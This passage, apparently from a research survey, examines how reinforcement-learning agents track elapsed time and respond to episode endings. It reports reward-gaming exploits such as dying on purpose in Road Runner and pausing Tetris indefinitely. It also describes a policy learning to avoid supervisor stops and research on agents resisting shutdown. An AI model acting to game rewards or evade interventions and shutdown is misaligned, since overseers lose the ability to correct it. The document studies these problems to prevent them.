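The CNN tried to get the soup almost from the start. The larger recurrent networks waited longer when the soup took longer to cook, and the LSTMs came closest to the true cooking time. These recurrent networks also filled the wait with many different sequences of actions, while the CNN used only a few. Pednekar and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the recurrent agents kept time internally instead of counting with a fixed routine of movements.

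The measure leaves out attempts that the agent breaks off, so an agent that tried the oven on every second step would be recorded as making its first check at about the right time, even if it had learned nothing about the cooking time.

The second task is harder to solve without timing. The oven runs for either a short or a long time and then signals that the soup is ready, and the agent has to take the soup to one of two counters depending on how long it cooked. Among runs that learned to deliver soup, 100% with the 125-unit LSTM, 93.8% with the 256-unit CTRNN and 8.3% with the CNN succeeded at this task. All the agents that learned the task also handled cooking times they had not met in training, taking soup cooked for shorter times to the "short" counter and soup cooked for longer times to the "long" counter.

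The CNN failed where Deverett's memoryless agent succeeded, possibly because the kitchen is so small. A gaze can take a long path across a screen, but the kitchen is a grid of only 12 or 15 cells, some of them filled by counters, so the agent has few positions it can use to track time.

Movement can still help an agent that has some memory. In another variant, the agent had to take the soup out at exactly the right step, and different oven signals meant different cooking times. Two runs of the 8-unit LSTM mastered four cooking times, more than any larger LSTM did. The small network used fewer different action sequences, so it may have been counting with its movements. Pednekar and colleagues treat the finding as preliminary because it rests on two runs.

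None of the agents showed all three numerical regularities of human timing. In people, the average response is proportional to the target interval, the spread of responses is proportional to the average, and the ratio of spread to average stays constant. Some agents showed one or two of these regularities.

In the two-counter task, the agents also differed from people in when they switched from answering "short" to answering "long". People who have learned a short and a long duration switch at up to about 90% of the ordinary average of the two. The agents' switching point followed the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two durations) and stayed below about 1.2 times that figure. For durations of 3 and 24 steps, people would switch at up to about 12 steps and the agents at up to about 10. The human figures came from earlier experiments, since nobody has yet tested people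 in the simulated kitchen.

### Timing an interval and tracking an episode

None of these interval tasks shows that an agent tracks the end of its episode. In each, a cue or the agent's own action starts the interval, and the reward depends on timing that interval or judging its length. In Deverett's task, an episode lasted 300 seconds or 50 trials, whichever came first. The recurrent agent's activity rose and fell within each trial. That pattern is enough to reproduce an interval, but it doesn't indicate whether the agent is in its second trial or its last.

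The rhythm in the video task has the same limitation. Each episode lasted 20 frames, and the agent had to mark every fourth one. A pure oscillation with a period of four frames is at the same point in its cycle at frames 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, so the agent can use it to time its marks but not to work out how close the episode is to ending.

An agent that tracks its episode may also have to time other events. One version of *Chronocooked* tested this with several ovens that started at different times. The recurrent agents succeeded in 79% of cases with two ovens, but in only about 25% with three. They did best on the oven they had started themselves. An agent doesn't control when its episode starts, though, and an episode usually lasts much longer than these cooking times.

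The most relevant evidence about episode time comes from a task that did not reward timing an interval. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to find a red ball in a small grid world while seeing only the area in front of them. Episodes stopped after 32 steps, and the reward for finding the ball shrank with each step. An LSTM agent succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than a smaller agent with no memory. The LSTM could have done better because it remembered where it had already looked.

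Most of the LSTM's advantage over the memoryless agent came from knowing the time. On new maps, a memoryless agent of the same size came within 3.3 points of the LSTM when it received the step number as an input. Making the memoryless agent larger without giving it the time did not measurably help. When Reveron-Fonseca erased an LSTM's memory at every step but gave it the step number, it also came within about 5 points of the LSTM with intact memory.

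The normal LSTM had no such input but still kept track of time. A linear model could read the step number from the trained network's state, but not from the current observation or from the LSTM with its memory erased.

This shows that an agent can track elapsed time within an episode without being given a clock or rewarded for timing an interval. It doesn't show that the agent expected the episode to stop at step 32. Reveron-Fonseca argues that knowing the time was useful because of the limit and the shrinking reward. But a clock also lets a memoryless agent act differently when it sees the same view again, for example by turning at first and walking forward later. This would help it search even without a limit. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change when the episode ends and see whether the agent's behaviour or value estimates change with it.

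## How to test whether an agent knows when its episode ends

A researcher can test whether an agent has information about the end of its episode by first observing the agent, then changing the time limit, the time input and finally the agent's internal activity. Each change rules out explanations that the earlier observations left open.

In the Last Moment problem, jumping gives a reward of 1 but puts the agent in a trap, where every later step gives a reward of −1. Suppose an agent trained with a limit of $T = 10$ steps stays put for nine steps and jumps on the tenth, for the maximum return of 1. Its score doesn't show whether it gets the time from memory, a time input or something in its surroundings.

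### Comparing the same state at different times

The simplest test is to plot the agent's actions and value estimates against the remaining time, comparing only visits to the same state. For the Queue of Cars problem, Pardo and colleagues mapped the probability of overtaking for each position and number of steps left. The car moves towards the exit as time passes, so in a plot that mixes positions, an agent that overtakes more often near the exit will look sensitive to the time limit even if it ignores the remaining time.

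Value estimates can show an effect of time even when actions can't. Once in the trap, the Last Moment agent has only one action, but its value still depends on the time left. Without discounting, being in the trap with $h$ steps left is worth $-h$. An estimate that rises from −9 to −1 during the episode therefore reflects the approaching end, while a constant estimate, like that of the time-unaware agent on InvertedPendulum, does not.

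Matching states is harder if the agent has a memory. Restoring a saved simulator state at a later step doesn't update the memory, so the researcher has to find cases where the agent naturally reaches the same state at different times. Even then, the plot shows only that behaviour varies with time, not how the agent tells the time.

### Changing the limit without telling the agent

The next test is to run the same agent with $T = 20$ and no further training. The step on which it jumps depends on its source of information.

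| What the agent uses | When it jumps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Its own count of elapsed steps | step 10 | −9 |
| An elapsed-time input | step 10 | −9 |
| A remaining-time input, in steps | step 20 | 1 |
| A remaining-time input, as a fraction of the limit | step 18 or 19 | −1 or 0 |
| A cue in its surroundings | when the cue appears | depends on the cue |

The agent misreads the fraction because 0.1 meant one step left in training and now means two. It may jump even earlier, at 0.15, because that value falls between 0.1 and 0.2, the two it learned to tell apart.

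Two of the sources lead to a jump at step 10. To distinguish them, the researcher can erase the agent's memory after step 5. An agent that keeps its own count should restart the count and jump at step 15, while one with an elapsed-time input should still jump at step 10.

An agent that responds only to a cue can look as if it has either kind of clock. Suppose a light came on just before the last step of every training episode. If the light still comes on at step 10 during the test, the agent will look as if it is counting steps, and if it comes on at step 20, the agent will look as if it is reading the remaining time. The researcher therefore has to move the light to another step, such as 14, and see whether the jump moves with it.

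Shortening the limit is less informative. Without a time input or a cue, the agent receives the same observations during the first five steps whether the limit is 5 or 10, so it has no reason to act differently.

Jumping at step 10 also doesn't prove that the agent expects the episode to end there, since training may have only taught it to jump at that step. The evidence that it expects the end is stronger if it also estimates the trap's value at about −1 on that step.

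An agent that acts strangely after step 10, beyond the trained limit, may be breaking down rather than responding to time. *Recursive Decoding* (2022) reports a similar breakdown in networks that generate sequences. An ordinary network's internal states clustered by time step, but once generation ran past the lengths used in training, the states moved into a small unfamiliar region and stayed there.

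### Making the agent wait

Distance travelled, score and the number of finished subtasks normally rise with time, so an agent may respond to one of these instead of to elapsed time. A researcher can separate them from time by making the agent wait.

In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) did this with a simulated robot that had to move a cube to a target between one and five times and then press a button. Its policy learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the confound is the same. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed moves 89% of the time.

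The policy's memory held 32 time-stamped images spread evenly over the episode. When Zhang and An held the robot still twice for five seconds, its successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 episodes, and the failures almost always came from pressing the button too early. When they repeated the pauses but kept them out of the memory, success returned to within three episodes of its normal level. The pauses had therefore caused the failures by changing what was in the memory, not by physically disturbing the robot.

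An early press could also mean that the policy treats the pauses as one extra move, however long they last. Zhang and An tested this with two 15-second pauses on tasks that required at least three repetitions. A policy that counted the pauses as a move would stop one repetition short, while a policy that read the time would stop after the first repetition. In a version they trained themselves, all 29 early presses in the final test came after the first repetition.

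Such comparisons need repeated runs. Two runs of the same condition differed by 8 episodes out of 50, so Zhang and An were cautious about differences of fewer than about 10 episodes.

### Giving the agent a false time

If the agent has a time input, the researcher can change only that input. If the Last Moment agent relies on it, adding 3 to the elapsed time should make the agent jump at step 7 instead of step 10.

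Zhang and An multiplied the time stamps in the robot's memory by 1.5, without any pauses. Success fell from 47 to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. When they halved the stamps, the robot made extra repetitions instead. The direction of these errors suggests that the robot used the stamps to judge elapsed time, because a false input that merely disrupted the policy would probably cause many kinds of error.

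False time values can also fall outside the range the agent saw in training. To avoid this, Zhang and An gave the images the time stamps of a normal 150-step episode, no matter how much time had passed. One repetition takes about 139 steps, so the stamps always indicated that the robot had done about one. The robot did extra repetitions in all 24 episodes that required three or more repetitions.

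An agent can get information about elapsed time from sources other than its input. Zhang and An trained a policy without time stamps, but pauses still cut its successes from 42 to 21 out of 50. Images from the pauses took up slots in its memory, which was enough to make it stop early.

### Reading time from internal activity

A researcher can look for internal timekeeping by recording the agent's activity over many episodes and training a simple model, called a probe, to predict the time from it. The probe is usually linear, meaning that its prediction is a weighted sum of the units' activity. A more complex probe may find information that a linear one misses, but it may also compute part of the answer itself. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) used a four-layer network to read maze layouts from an agent's memory because a linear probe did poorly.

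The test data should come from episodes that the probe was not trained on. Lin and colleagues split individual moments at random, so the training and test data could both include moments from the same trial, which can make a probe look better than it is. Zhang and An put each episode entirely in either the training or the test data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which describes probes for a language-model agent, keeps all runs of a task on the same side of the split. It also compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the token position and the number of turns.

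Another control is to train the same probe on the agent's current observation. Deverett and colleagues found that a memoryless agent used its gaze to keep time. Without this control, a probe on the units of such an agent could wrongly suggest an internal clock.

An untrained network provides a third control, and for recurrent networks it is essential. Take a single memory unit that starts at zero and follows the rule

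$$h_{t+1} = 0.9\,h_t + 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_t = 10\,(1 - 0.9^t).$$

The unit's activity is 1.0 after one step, 4.1 after five, 6.5 after ten and 8.8 after twenty. Nobody trained it to keep time, but its activity is different at every step, so anyone who knows the rule can work out the elapsed time. A large untrained network contains many such changing signals, and a linear probe can combine them. Resetting the memory at the start of each trial, as Lin and colleagues did, helps the probe because the signals always start from the same point.

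How well a probe performs on an untrained network depends on what it has to predict. In the 3D mazes, a probe on an untrained recurrent model predicted the layout only marginally better than a constant guess. In Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, probes predicted scores, clocks and similar display variables from game images processed by an untrained network. They scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for always guessing the most common value and 0.87 for the best network trained without labels.

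If the time limit never varies, none of these controls can separate elapsed from remaining time, because a probe that can read one can also read the other. The researcher therefore has to vary the limit and give the agent some sign of it. If the limit is 10 or 20 steps with equal probability, a probe that relies only on elapsed time will misjudge the remaining time by at least 5 steps on average during the first ten steps. A probe with a smaller error over those steps must be using information about the limit.

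Even an accurate probe may rely on something other than elapsed time. Zhang and An's probe predicted elapsed time from the memory of a policy without time stamps, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 on one task and 0.89 on another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When they inserted pauses totalling 200 steps, the probe's estimate rose by 56% of that amount on the first task and 27% on the second, compared with about 99% for the policy with time stamps. Zhang and An drew no conclusion, because only the first result met the 50% threshold they had set in advance. The probe may have relied partly on changes in the scene, which normally accompany the passage of time.

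### Changing the decoded signal

A probe can find information that the agent never uses. To test whether the agent uses it, the researcher has to change the signal inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

In the Last Moment problem, the researcher could record the agent's memory after step 7 and copy it into the agent after step 3. If the memory holds the count, the agent should jump three steps later, at step 6. The researcher could also add activity in the pattern of the probe's weights, which raises the decoded time. As a control, the researcher should test an equally strong random pattern, because any large disturbance might change the behaviour.

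Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tried the second method on a language model. They first trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in the model's response. On school mathematics problems, the average error was 34.5 tokens, compared with 70.2 for always guessing the median and about 67 for probes trained on shuffled labels. In a separate set of runs, the probe's error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for counting down from a length predicted at the end of the question. The model's activity during the response therefore contained information about the remaining length beyond the initial prediction and the number of tokens already written.

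Adding or subtracting the probe's pattern at one layer changed the average response length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, with larger additions giving longer responses. The pattern can therefore control length, but Merzouk and colleagues point out that the model may not normally use it. They did not test a random pattern. They chose the layer after trying three, and at one of the others, adding the pattern made responses shorter.

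*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) takes a similar approach to diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually removing noise. Probes could recover the current denoising step from the activity at a single token, and a related signal could steer the model.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. If disabling time cells does no special harm, as in Lin's agents, information about time may still be spread over so many units that no small group is essential.

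### What researchers have decoded so far

Few studies seem to decode the time left before an imposed limit from a trained game-playing or navigation agent. Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world experiment comes closest, but its limit never varied, so the probe could not distinguish elapsed time from remaining time.

Other probes of game-playing agents have looked for plans. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, used the hidden states of an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 to predict subgoals minutes before it carried them out. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes on an agent that solves Sokoban box-pushing puzzles. The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 from a different set of levels, and they predicted features of the puzzle that depended on the agent's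 future behaviour. An agent can plan its next moves without any information about when the episode will end.

Counts of completed events are closer to elapsed time. In a task with repeated laps of a track, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on half of their data to predict the number of laps from the network's activity, and it was nearly perfect on the other half. Each lap takes time, so a network that tracked only time could produce the same result unless the laps varied in length.

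Anand and colleagues decoded the time remaining in the game Boxing from image encoders, with a score of 0.92 for their best method. The encoders were trained without rewards and were not agents. Boxing displays a countdown on the screen, so the probe showed that the encoder had captured the displayed number.

Merzouk and colleagues' probes also predict remaining length, but only for responses that the language model ends itself. They excluded every response that reached the 1,024-token limit, so the results don't show whether the model had any information about that limit.

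## When ending or prolonging an episode pays

An agent can often influence when its episode ends, by finishing the task, crashing, giving up or staying out of danger. It receives no reward after termination, so it gains by ending the episode if it expects a negative return from continuing, and by prolonging it if it expects a positive one. The agent doesn't need a clock for this, because its learned values already reflect the return it would lose or avoid by ending the episode.

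### Quitting early but not late

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −0.1 for every step, −1 for crashing, which ends the episode, and 10 for completing its task. Without discounting, an attempt that takes 20 steps and succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected return of $10p - 2$. Crashing at once returns −1, so the attempt is better only if $p$ exceeds 0.1.

An untrained robot may succeed far less often than that, so early in training it can raise its return by crashing immediately. The more often it crashes, the fewer attempts it has to learn from. A designer can remove this incentive by raising the crash penalty to 2, because a failed attempt never lowers the return by more than 2.

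The robot's best choice also depends on the remaining time. The table compares crashing with idling once the robot has no chance of success.

| Steps left | Return from idling | Return from crashing now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.0 | −1 | crash |
| 11 | −1.1 | −1 | crash |
| 10 | −1.0 | −1 | either |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1 | idle |

A time-aware robot should crash if it ruins its attempt on the fifth of 20 steps, but wait if it ruins it on the fifteenth. A time-unaware robot has to treat the two cases alike. If it is equally likely to be in the hopeless state with any number of steps from 1 to 20 left, waiting returns −1.05 on average. Crashing then looks slightly better even on the last step, when waiting would reduce its return by only 0.1.

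If the limit exists only for training and the learner bootstraps past it, idling forever has a value of −10 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the hopeless robot should crash no matter how few steps remain. Handling the cut-off correctly therefore strengthens the incentive to quit in this case.

### Rewards for staying alive

Designers of walking tasks often add a constant reward for every step on which the robot stays upright. In a run of fixed length, this constant doesn't change which policy is best. If the robot can affect the length, the constant favours long runs.

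For example, suppose a robot earns 1 per step for being upright and another 2 per step for walking, and a fall ends the episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, standing still for ever is worth 100. If walking carries a probability $q$ of falling at each step, it is worth

$$\frac{3}{1 - 0.99\,(1-q)},$$

which drops below 100 when $q$ exceeds about 2%. A robot that falls more than once every 50 steps therefore does better by standing still, although walking pays three times as much per step. The Hopper that learned to stay in place, in the experiments by Pardo and colleagues, faced a similar trade-off.

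*ProRL* (2026), a paper on recommender systems that choose a sequence of items, proves in a simplified model that such a reward lengthens episodes. The agent decides only whether to stop, with the same probability at every step, up to some maximum length. If the expected reward of each further step stays above a positive minimum, gradient training drives the stopping probability to zero and the average length to the maximum. With a maximum of 20 steps, a stopping probability of 0.5 gives an average length of 2.0 steps, 0.1 gives 8.8 and 0.01 gives 18.2. At 0.1 reward per step, lowering the stopping probability from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the return from 0.20 to 1.82, even if the extra items are no better than the first.

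A designer can add a survival bonus without meaning to. Suppose $f$ measures the effort of a movement on a scale from 0 to 1, and the designer writes the reward as $1-f$ rather than $-f$ so that it is never negative. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) show in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, when unsafe actions can end the stream of rewards, adding a constant $\kappa$ to every reward adds $\kappa$ times the probability that the agent survives until a random time, drawn to match the discount factor. They used this effect deliberately when training a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles to walk. They relied on the constant in $1-f$ to encourage survival and did not need to tune a separate weight for it.

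Discounting can also give an agent a reason to shorten or prolong an episode. An extra turn that changes nothing multiplies the value of every later reward by $\gamma$, an effect that *ProCredit* (2026) calls a "length tax". In experiments with language-model agents, discounting shortened runs at all three levels of task difficulty. If the final reward is negative, the agent gains by delaying it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 1 counts for only 0.37 if the agent delays it by 100 steps.

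### Dying in Road Runner and pausing in Tetris

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while running from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that learning agents were already known to discover in this game. The agent dies at a precise moment so that it has to repeat part of Level 1. It earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

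The exploit depends on rewards continuing after the agent loses this life. If the learner had treated each lost life as a termination, it would not have counted points after the death, and dying would have been the better choice only if continuing would have lost points on average.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent all deaths on Level 1. A person watched the agent for 4.5 hours and blocked dangerous actions, and a network trained on those decisions then took over. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found another version of the exploit. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The position looked unlike any other, which is presumably why the network failed to block it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the network, which cut deaths from one per 500 frames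 to one per 10,000. Without blocking, the agent died about once every 200 frames.

Frequent deaths do not prove that an agent seeks them. The death rate also spiked several times before the agent found the new exploit, but Saunders and colleagues did not count those spikes as exploits because reward fell during them. In another experiment, they let the agent die but made the penalty larger than any return it could gain. The agent still sometimes got stuck in a policy that led to a quick death. It therefore helps to check whether reward rises or falls as deaths become more common.

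Playfun, a Tetris-playing program from 2013, shows the opposite behaviour. It is not a reinforcement learning agent. It uses a recording of a person's play to find numbers in the game's memory that tend to rise, then searches for button presses that raise them, simulating up to 800 frames ahead. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly and completed no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

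Playfun may have paused Tetris partly because pausing itself counted as slight progress, and not only to avoid losing. In the game Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames on its last life, until its search happened to find a promising way to continue. Its developer suggests that paused frames probably counted as modest progress because numbers such as the position in the music kept rising.

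The same program gave up lives when losing one did little to set it back. In Super Mario Bros., it jumped into an easily avoidable pit at the start of a level. Its goals did not include the number of lives left, the death set it back by only one screen, and its other options probably led to no progress. Both behaviours came from searching a few hundred frames ahead, so neither required a learned sense of when a game ends.

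### How endings reveal the reward in imitation learning

In imitation learning, the agent receives demonstrations from an expert and no reward from the task. One common approach trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and rewards the agent for steps that resemble the expert's. Designers can compute this reward in several ways from $D$, the probability the discriminator assigns to a step being the expert's.

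| Reward per step | Sign | Effect if an ending is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | always positive | the agent holds on |
| $\log D$ | always negative | the agent ends the episode early |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | either | the agent tends to end early at first, while its steps are easy to recognize |

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that these methods implicitly give zero reward after the end, which biases what the agent learns. Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead go back to the first state once before finishing. With the positive reward, a discriminator trained on these two routes gives about 0.30 for the step from the first state to the second, 0.48 for the step to the goal and almost nothing for the step back (the figures use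 base-10 logarithms). At $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are

$$\text{expert: } 0.30 + 0.99 \times 0.48 \approx 0.77, \qquad \text{loop: } 0.30 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.30 + 0.97 \times 0.48 \approx 1.06 .$$

The agent earns more than the expert by visiting the first state twice. With these rewards, this loop remains better unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.73.

A better discriminator wouldn't solve this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and zero for any other. With a fixed reward of 1, the expert's route in the example returns 1.99, less than the loop's 2.95.

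The same bias can make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5, which gives the same positive reward on every step. Without demonstrations, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent that had copied the expert's actions directly. Hopper's real reward includes 1 for each step upright, so an agent that only stood for the full 1,000 steps would score about as much. Falling ends the episode in this task and cuts off the positive reward, so the agent could learn to avoid falling from the endings alone.

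The remedy is to let the discriminator judge what happens after the end. When an episode terminates, Kostrikov and colleagues send the agent to an absorbing state, which it can never leave. An extra number in the observation marks this state, and the discriminator learns a reward $r_a$ for being there. The return from the last real step then becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}.$$

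If the expert finishes its episodes, the absorbing state appears in the demonstrations and receives a good reward. The state receives a poor reward if the expert never falls, because only the agent's failures lead there. In the looping example, suppose $r_a$ is 0.30 and the other rewards stay the same. The expert's route is now worth about 30.2 and the loop about 29.9, because the loop reaches the absorbing state two steps later.

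Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. With the positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it quickly learned to imitate them when the absorbing state was included. The method adds an absorbing state only after a termination, so a cut-off imposed by the training set-up doesn't look like something the expert chose.

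The remedy has some practical drawbacks. Computing the infinite sum directly with the formula was much less stable than learning the absorbing state's value step by step. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) also notes that the remedy turns a finite task into an endless one and requires extra code around each environment.

### A survival incentive in recorded data

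Offline methods, which train an agent only on a fixed set of recorded runs, can also give it an incentive to keep going. The agent can't try out actions the data don't cover, so these methods are often pessimistic, meaning they assign those actions low values. Li and colleagues named the resulting incentive the "survival instinct" in 2023.

Suppose someone replaces every reward in the data with zero, and a pessimistic learner assumes a loss of 1 whenever it does something the data don't cover. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that leaves the data after ten steps is worth about −0.9, while one that stays within the data indefinitely is worth 0. The learner therefore chooses to stay within the data, although no recorded reward favours doing so. If most of the data come from robots that walked without falling, staying within the data also means walking without falling.

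The incentive comes from what the data cover, not from the endings themselves. If the data include many falls and the learner treats each as an ordinary termination, a fall is also worth 0, and the learner has no incentive to avoid it. A good score from an offline agent is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the rewards, unless the researcher also trains it with false rewards for comparison.

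### The hidden penalty for a crash

Recording an event as a termination adds a penalty that isn't in the reward function. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) measured this penalty on a small self-driving race car. After a collision, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall, and driving resumes a few seconds later. Standard methods still treat the collision as the end of the episode, so the learner loses all the reward the car would earn after recovering.

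If recovery takes $k$ steps and the return after recovery is $G$, the delay should reduce the return by $(1-\gamma^k)\,G$. In simulation, recovery took 38 steps on average, and the typical return far from a collision was about 26. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the delay therefore reduces the return by about 8, but termination removes the full 26, in addition to the explicit collision penalty. Termination overstates the loss more when recovery is faster, because a shorter delay loses less of the return.

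Truncation also gives the wrong penalty if the learner bootstraps from the state after recovery as though no time had passed, because the delay then goes unpenalized. Honda and colleagues instead discount that state's value by the actual recovery time, and they subtract the average reward from each step's reward to stabilize learning. The table shows the results on one simulated track, where test episodes ended at the first collision.

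| Treatment of a collision in training | Average return | Test episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 52.9 | 70% |
| Truncation with recovery treated as instant | 11.1 | 100% |
| Actual recovery time | 47.4 | 50% |
| Actual recovery time, average reward subtracted | 139.7 | 3% |

Cars trained with no penalty for recovery drove too aggressively. Cars trained with the hidden penalty were not safe either, apparently because their value network failed to learn the sharp drop in value just before a collision. Correcting the recovery time produced a large gain only when the researchers also subtracted the average reward.

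On a real track, the full method averaged 2.00 metres per second, compared with 1.36 for the version with terminations, but the researchers trained each only once. With a different learning algorithm in simulation, the correction improved the return on two tracks and reduced it on a third.

### Interventions recorded as terminations

An emergency stop by a human supervisor raises the same problem. The stop ends the run, so a programmer may record it as a termination. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) found in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that recording it this way can teach a policy to avoid being stopped, even when the stop carries no penalty.

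Pronovost and colleagues fine-tuned policies that could already do part of a task, using stops from a simulated supervisor that normally gave a reward of −1 each. To isolate the effect of the ending, they set this reward to zero throughout an experiment with a simulated lunar lander. The agent had nothing new to learn, so it should have kept its original behaviour. But when the stops counted as terminations, it learned to avoid them, and its success rate in landing collapsed.

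The lander could lose credit when an episode ended because its objective included more than the intervention reward. The method also gives credit at each step for acting unpredictably and for choosing actions that are likely under the original policy, and termination cuts off all later credit of this kind. If every term had been zero, ending the episode would have made no difference.

Recording the stops as truncations removes this hidden penalty, because the learner then bootstraps from its estimate of the return that would have followed each stop. The evidence comes from a simulation with no human subjects, but the update rule predicts the same effect on a physical robot whose expected future return is positive.

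Truncation does not remove an explicit penalty for being stopped. When Pronovost and colleagues kept the reward of −1 and had the supervisor stop the lander if it came down too fast near the ground, a policy trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, so it had no interventions but never landed. A policy trained with their method, which also keeps the policy close to its original behaviour, learned to land.

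Ending episodes early also deprives the agent of experience. Pronovost and colleagues tested their method with false alarms that ended episodes at random. The agent still landed in 91% of tests when false alarms were frequent enough to interrupt about 90% of normal-length episodes, but in only 61% when they were frequent enough to interrupt 99%.

If a designer wants the agent to avoid interventions, an explicit penalty is easier to control than the one implicit in ending the episode. *Res-HIL* (2026), on training robot hands with human help, subtracts $\lambda\rho^i$ from the reward $i$ steps before an intervention, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and $\rho$ makes it fade for earlier steps. It penalizes a fixed number of steps before each intervention, and only for the first few interventions in an episode. With $\lambda = 0.05$, $\rho = 0.9$, ten penalized steps and at most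 three penalized interventions, for example, the total can't exceed 0.98, which keeps it below a success reward of 1. The implicit penalty has no such cap and grows as the agent learns to earn more.

### Making an agent neutral about length

Some researchers want agents to have no incentive to change the length of their episodes. They worry that an agent may resist shutdown because it expects to gain more by continuing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a proposal by Thornley, which Cullen and colleagues tested in 2026. Under this proposal, an agent should have preferences only between episodes of the same length. For example, it may prefer three coins to two in a ten-step episode, but should have no preference between a ten-step episode and a twenty-step one. When both lengths are available, it should choose between them at random.

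The agent is trained with a reward called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories", which is reduced each time the agent repeats an episode length within a series. Suppose the agent plays two episodes, can make each one short or long, and earns 1 for a perfect performance at either length, with a 10% cut for repeating a length. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.9. One that chooses by coin flip repeats a length half the time and earns 1.95 on average. An agent that doesn't remember the first episode can't do better than that, so training favours random choice.

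Cullen and colleagues scored their agents on Neutrality, which is high when the agent chooses different lengths about equally often, and on Usefulness, which measures how well it performs at each length. In small gridworlds, agents trained with DReST scored near the maximum on both. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that Cullen and colleagues measure Usefulness relative to the length of the history. If a short episode offers one coin and a long one offers ten, an agent that chooses between them at random and collects every coin available gets a perfect score. But it averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect ten, so neutrality would be a large loss for a user who wanted the coins.

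Random choice also doesn't guarantee that the agent stops when people want it to. If a perfectly neutral agent can prolong an episode without giving anything up, it does so about half the time. The proposal protects people mainly when the agent would have to give something up to prolong the episode, because an agent that doesn't care about length has no reason to do that.

The method may also fail if the agent can work out where it is in the series. In the two-episode example, an agent that remembers choosing a short episode first can choose a long one next and earn 2. It would therefore prefer the long one in the second episode, and would give up as much as 10% of its reward to get it. A designer would have to keep information about earlier episodes out of the agent's memory and surroundings, which is difficult if the agent's past actions leave traces.

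Even a perfectly neutral agent could resist other kinds of control. It still prefers some histories to others of the same length, so it could gain by stopping an operator from changing its task halfway through a run, if the run would last the same time either way.

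## Last-step behaviour and how random endings change it

An agent that can't change when its episode ends can still exploit the ending. On the last step, any action that brings a reward now and a penalty later becomes attractive, because the episode ends before the penalty arrives. The jump into the trap in the Last Moment problem is the simplest example. Robots and players in repeated games face the same incentive.

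### The Hopper's final leap

Pardo and colleagues trained the Hopper in 300-step episodes and gave the time-aware agent the remaining time as an input. The simulation ends an episode early if the robot's body drops below 0.7 metres, so a robot that falls mid-episode loses all the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. That loss shrinks to nothing as the time limit approaches. The time-aware agent learned to hop normally and then reliably throw itself forward just before step 300, in a leap that would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. The time-unaware agent never learned this leap.

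Whether the robot should lunge depends on how many steps remain. As an invented example, suppose hopping earns 3 per step, while a lunge earns 5 per step for ten steps and then leaves the robot on the ground, earning nothing. With 100 steps left, lunging immediately earns 20 more than hopping over the first ten steps but loses the 270 that hopping would earn over the other 90. With 16 steps left, lunging immediately earns 50, which is 2 more than hopping to the end. The best plan is to hop until ten steps remain and then lunge, which earns the extra 20 without losing any later reward.

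The leap at the end of the episode is the correct solution if the task is to cover as much ground as possible in 300 steps. The task is badly specified if the designer cares about something that happens after the end but left it out of the reward. A physical robot has to survive its landing, for example, so the designer should penalize a bad final pose. If the robot should keep hopping, the time limit is a truncation and the learner should bootstrap past it. Running the trained agent for another hundred steps is a simple way to check whether the result is acceptable.

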